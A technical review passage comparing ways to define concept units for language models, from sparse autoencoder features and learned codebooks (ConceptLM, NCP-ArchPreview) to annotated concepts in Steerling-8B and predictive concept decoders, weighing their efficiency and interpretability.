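Here *h* accounts for how often a feature is active. *J* is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other features. Strong values of either sign suggest a shared shape. On a BatchTopK autoencoder, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Similarity between decoder directions didn't reveal these groups, so the similarity penalties and filters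 described earlier would not find them.

### How the defenders reply

Bhalla and colleagues also partly defend sparse autoencoders, arguing that several of their well-known failures come from reading features one at a time. There are many equally good ways to cut a ring into patches, so two training runs can learn different sets of features that both describe the ring accurately. Steering with one feature may fail because it pushes the hidden state off the curve, and a feature's name may sound arbitrary because it describes only one patch. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that in GPT-2, the features that changed from seed to seed still covered nearly the same part of the space.

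Even with this explanation for the instability, retraining the autoencoder changes the meaning of a target index. Bhalla and colleagues also describe their own grouping method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

Leask and colleagues think features can be useful without being canonical, and advise people to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that works best for the task. This seems right for pretraining, where the goal is to improve the student's performance. It is less reassuring for filtering, because a good score on one task doesn't show that every part of a concept has been removed.

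### Codebooks learned from the model's own states

ConceptLM, the model from Liu and colleagues, needs neither a teacher nor a sparse autoencoder. It learns its units while it trains.

1. The lower layers process the text, and the model averages the hidden states of every four tokens into one vector.
2. It cuts that vector into segments, as many as it has attention heads. Each segment has its own codebook of 64 learned vectors, and training moves the nearest one toward the segment.
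3. A few extra layers read the averaged vectors so far. For each segment of the next group, they assign weights to the 64 codebook vectors.
4. The weighted sums, joined end to end, are the predicted concept.
5. The model adds this prediction to the hidden states of the tokens it covers, with a delay so that no token has access to its own future, and the upper layers predict the next token.

With *c* for the actual average of a group, *ĉ* for the prediction and *M* for the number of groups, the concept loss is

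$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M} \lVert \hat{c}_m - c_m \rVert^2$$

The target is therefore the continuous average, and the codebook only restricts what the model can predict. Suppose a segment has two numbers and its codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it predicts (0.75, 0.25). If the true segment is (0.8, 0.1), the squared-error loss is 0.025, regardless of which codebook vector is nearer to the true segment. CoCoMix's loss, by contrast, depends only on which indices are correct.

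Grouping tokens also means that the extra layers need little computation, because they process one position for every four tokens, whereas CoCoMix's later layers process two positions for every token. Liu and colleagues report that ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary GPT-2 model with 76% of the tokens, or with 81% of the computation. Adding the method to an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced no clear gain. After training on 9.6 billion more tokens, the model averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for plain continued training.

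Comparing ConceptLM with ContextLM gives some indication of how much the codebooks contribute. ContextLM, an earlier model from an overlapping group of researchers, also works on groups of tokens but has no codebook. ConceptLM's perplexity on OpenWebText was 0.1 to 0.2 lower at the four GPT-2 sizes, but ContextLM was slightly ahead on the Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Within ConceptLM, changing the number of vectors per codebook from 8 to 256 kept perplexity on the main held-out text between 12.62 and 12.70. If the vectors stood for distinct concepts, one might expect their number to matter more, although the segments combine, so even 8 vectors per codebook allow a huge number of combinations.

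*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, September 2026) scaled up the design. The model has 16 lower layers, 8 concept layers and 16 upper layers, with 32 codebooks of 128 vectors each. After 51.3% of the tokens, it reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data. At the end of this stage, its average benchmark score was 49.0, compared with 46.6 for OLMo-3-7B. After a further 100 billion tokens of selected data, the lead shrank from 2.5 points to 0.6, and OLMo-3-7B was ahead on code.

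The 51.3% figure comes from comparing the new 40-layer model with a released 32-layer one. The team also trained matched models on the first 200 billion tokens with the same recipe. NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat an ordinary model with the same compute per token. It came close to but did not beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, which needs about 18% more compute. This is a good result for the architecture as a whole, which includes more than concepts.

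One addition is a set of learned connections that let each layer draw on all earlier ones. These connections are unrelated to concepts and could be added to any transformer. They lowered the loss by 0.032 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 3-billion-parameter comparison where both models had them, the concept layers and concept loss together lowered it by only 0.010, at almost equal compute. The ratio between these figures is only a rough guide, because they come from different model sizes and the first is from the end of a run while the second is an average over a whole run. Even so, I wouldn't credit most of the headline saving to concept prediction.

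The concept loss itself lowered the training loss somewhat in the 200-billion-token runs, although it had not lowered perplexity on the main text in the smaller ConceptLM ablation discussed earlier.

A finetuning experiment gives better evidence that NCP-ArchPreview uses its codebooks. The team trained only the codebooks and their prediction heads, 17 million parameters in all, on math problems. The math average rose from 30.6 to 34.8, slightly more than when the same number of parameters were trained with LoRA, a standard method for efficient finetuning. On trivia questions, LoRA gained about twice as much as codebook training.

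The codebook entries don't need to represent concepts for this to work. Each entry describes a 128-number slice of a hidden state averaged over four tokens, and there is little reason for a slice to match a concept because the axes of a hidden state have no special status. The codebook results suggest that a discrete vocabulary can help a model even if its entries don't represent concepts. They can't establish this for targets like CoCoMix's, because the codebook models are trained to match a continuous vector.

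### Concepts fixed before training

For Steerling-8B, the company Guide Labs instead chose named concepts first and built the model around them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that most interpretability tools are applied to models that weren't trained to make the explanations valid. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and a sparse feature can help reconstruct a hidden state without playing a part in the model's computation.

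No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs made one with a pipeline called Atlas, which generated hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. The company then trained an annotation model to mark the concepts in any passage and ran it over more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

In the language model, a concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens. The annotations train the activations of the 33,000 named concepts. Since no list covers everything, there is also room for about 101,000 concepts that the model discovers for itself, and a remainder that belongs to no concept. With *e* for the concepts' directions, *c* and *u* for the activations of named and discovered concepts, *r* for the remainder and *W*ᵧ for the output weights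 of token *y*, the token's score is in simplified form

$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\,(e_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(e'_j \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

Because the score is a plain sum, each concept's share of it is exact. If a "web addresses" concept contributes 1.8 to the score of "website", removing it lowers the score by 1.8. CoCoMix's attribution scores can only estimate such an effect, because many nonlinear layers lie between the feature and the output. However, the sum doesn't explain why a concept is active, and the transformer that computes the activations is as opaque as any other.

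Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always writing the next one. It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. A model trained on less compute should be somewhat behind anyway, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The scaling experiments are more informative. Madsen and colleagues trained both diffusion and ordinary next-token models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of compute. The concept layer reduced efficiency by a small, fixed amount at every scale, and the models became better at predicting the annotated concepts as compute increased.

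Steerling's concepts make pretraining slightly less efficient, while CoCoMix's features are meant to make it more efficient. But Steerling's units are readable from the start, and an index keeps its name if someone trains a new model on the same annotations. Their quality depends on the annotation model, though, which labels whole chunks of text rather than individual tokens. A concept missing from the list can end up among the 101,000 discovered ones, which have no names until someone interprets them, much like ordinary sparse features.

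The objection about unused features applies less to CoCoMix than to interpretability tools in general, because the student's later layers receive its predicted features. But those layers also receive the student's hidden states, so the student can bypass the features, just as Steerling can use the remainder.

An autoencoder can also use concepts fixed in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) give each concept on a list its own block of ten entries in the code. The block is zero unless the concept is present, and training learns its values together with the decoder, so the method needs neither a sparsity penalty nor an encoder. They trained it on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair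 colour in all of the more than 50 images they checked, including combinations absent from training, though other parts of an image sometimes changed too. They say hair colour may be an easy case. For language models, the method would still need annotations from something like Atlas.

### Units defined by prediction

A sparse autoencoder learns whatever features help reconstruct the hidden state, so CoCoMix needs attribution scores to pick out the useful ones. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead trains its concepts to help predict later text. The method splits each passage into three 16-token segments. Llama 3.1 8B reads the first two, and a linear encoder with top-K selection turns each hidden state from the second into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second, lightly finetuned copy of Llama then predicts the third segment from those concepts alone.

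With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the predictive concepts were easier to interpret than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more data, the concepts' interpretability scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and autoencoders with *k* = 50 overtook them. Raising *k* did not help the predictive concepts. Autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's output instead of its hidden states levelled off in the same way, which suggests that the prediction objective is the cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that this objective may be too easy, so that the model eventually has nothing more to learn from it.

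They also added known concepts, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's hidden states and checked which dictionary entries responded. Both dictionaries reliably contained at least one related entry, but the sparse autoencoder's entries were more often directly relevant. But when they gave the second copy of Llama a frozen sparse autoencoder instead of the encoder it had trained with, it did poorly on questions about what the first copy assumed about a user. The units that were better for a human reader were therefore less useful to another model. This is a reason to worry about choosing training targets by how well they can be named, although no one has used predictive concepts as targets for pretraining.

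A theoretical proposal also starts from prediction. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, suppose that hidden concepts *z* generate text, and ask what a model trained to predict the next token must then represent. Under certain conditions, they show that its representation of a context *x* is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\bigl[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\; \ldots;\; \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\bigr] + b$$

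The model's representation is a weighted mixture of the concepts' log-probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, while a concept with a probability of 1% has a log-probability of −4.6. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, however, treats zero as absence. The proposed method therefore undoes the logarithm and applies the sparsity constraint to the probabilities. It reportedly does better than sparse autoencoders on a test covering 113 datasets.

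Units that represent a concept's probability would suit a student model well, because a probability is a natural prediction target and keeps the uncertainty that an index discards. But the theorem requires the context to determine the concepts almost completely, and it often doesn't halfway through a sentence. The theorem also describes the representation at the top of the network, from which the model directly predicts tokens, while CoCoMix uses representations from the middle.

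### The alternatives side by side

| Method | Source of units | Readability | Teacher needed? | Largest test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoMix | Sparse autoencoder on another model's hidden states | Many features have names, of uneven quality | Yes, during training | 1.38B parameters, 200B tokens | No test against random targets |
| ConceptLM | Codebooks learned during training | None shown | No | 1.5B from scratch; 8B with continued training | Concept losses add little beyond the extra layers |
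| NCP-ArchPreview | Codebooks learned during training | None shown | No | 8.9B parameters, 5.73T tokens | Much of the gain may come from other changes |
| Steerling-8B | Concepts annotated in the text, plus discovered ones | High for named concepts | No, but it needs an annotation model | 8B parameters, 1.35T tokens | Small loss of efficiency; depends on the annotations |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Concepts that help predict later text | Similar to sparse features, then levels off | They interpret an existing model | 8B model, 144M tokens | Untested as training targets |

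No single experiment compares all these methods, and their headline numbers can't be used to rank them. CoCoMix needed 21.5% fewer tokens than a baseline that had as many active weights but used less compute per token. NCP-ArchPreview needed 48.7% fewer tokens than a smaller released model. Steerling's figure measures how little performance it lost, and Predictive Concept Decoders were not designed to improve the model they read. CoCoMix did compare features with whole hidden states, but it changed the loss function and the content of the targets as well as the unit, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

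A fair test would keep the student, the text and the total compute the same, counting the compute used by any teacher or annotation model, and change only the targets. It should include an ordinary model with NCP-ArchPreview's connections between layers, since these seem to provide a large benefit on their own.

### Which unit for which purpose

The codebook models are the most promising starting point for reducing pretraining compute. NCP-ArchPreview reached the same loss as OLMo-3-7B with roughly 55% of the compute, even though it uses about 6% more per token. The largest CoCoMix student needed about 1.3 times its baseline's compute, not counting the teacher's. In separate scaling experiments, with training settings tuned at each compute level, the Intern-NCP Team found their design 1.74 times as compute-efficient as OLMo-3's. A developer could adopt the connections and the concept layers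 first, and keep the concept loss only if it still helps at the intended scale. CoCoMix, particularly the version that predicts features without inserting vectors, is still worth trying when text is scarce and a suitable teacher already exists.

The choice of unit for inspecting a model depends on whether the model already exists. Sparse features are the practical choice for a finished model because they can be fitted to it after training and can reveal concepts that nobody listed. They are preferably read in groups where a concept seems to lie on a curve. For someone training a new model who knows which concepts matter, Steerling's approach gives an exact account of how much each named concept contributed to an output, which sparse features can't provide. Codebook entries are of little use for inspection until someone shows that they mean something.

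Annotated concepts have an even stronger advantage for filtering training data. Atlas marks concepts in the text, so a developer could use the annotations to remove passages about an unwanted subject before training any kind of model. Deleting a feature from CoCoMix's targets leaves those passages in the training data. Sparse features could still help find passages the annotations missed. A developer could identify features that are much more active on the removed passages than elsewhere, then search the remaining text for places where those features are active.
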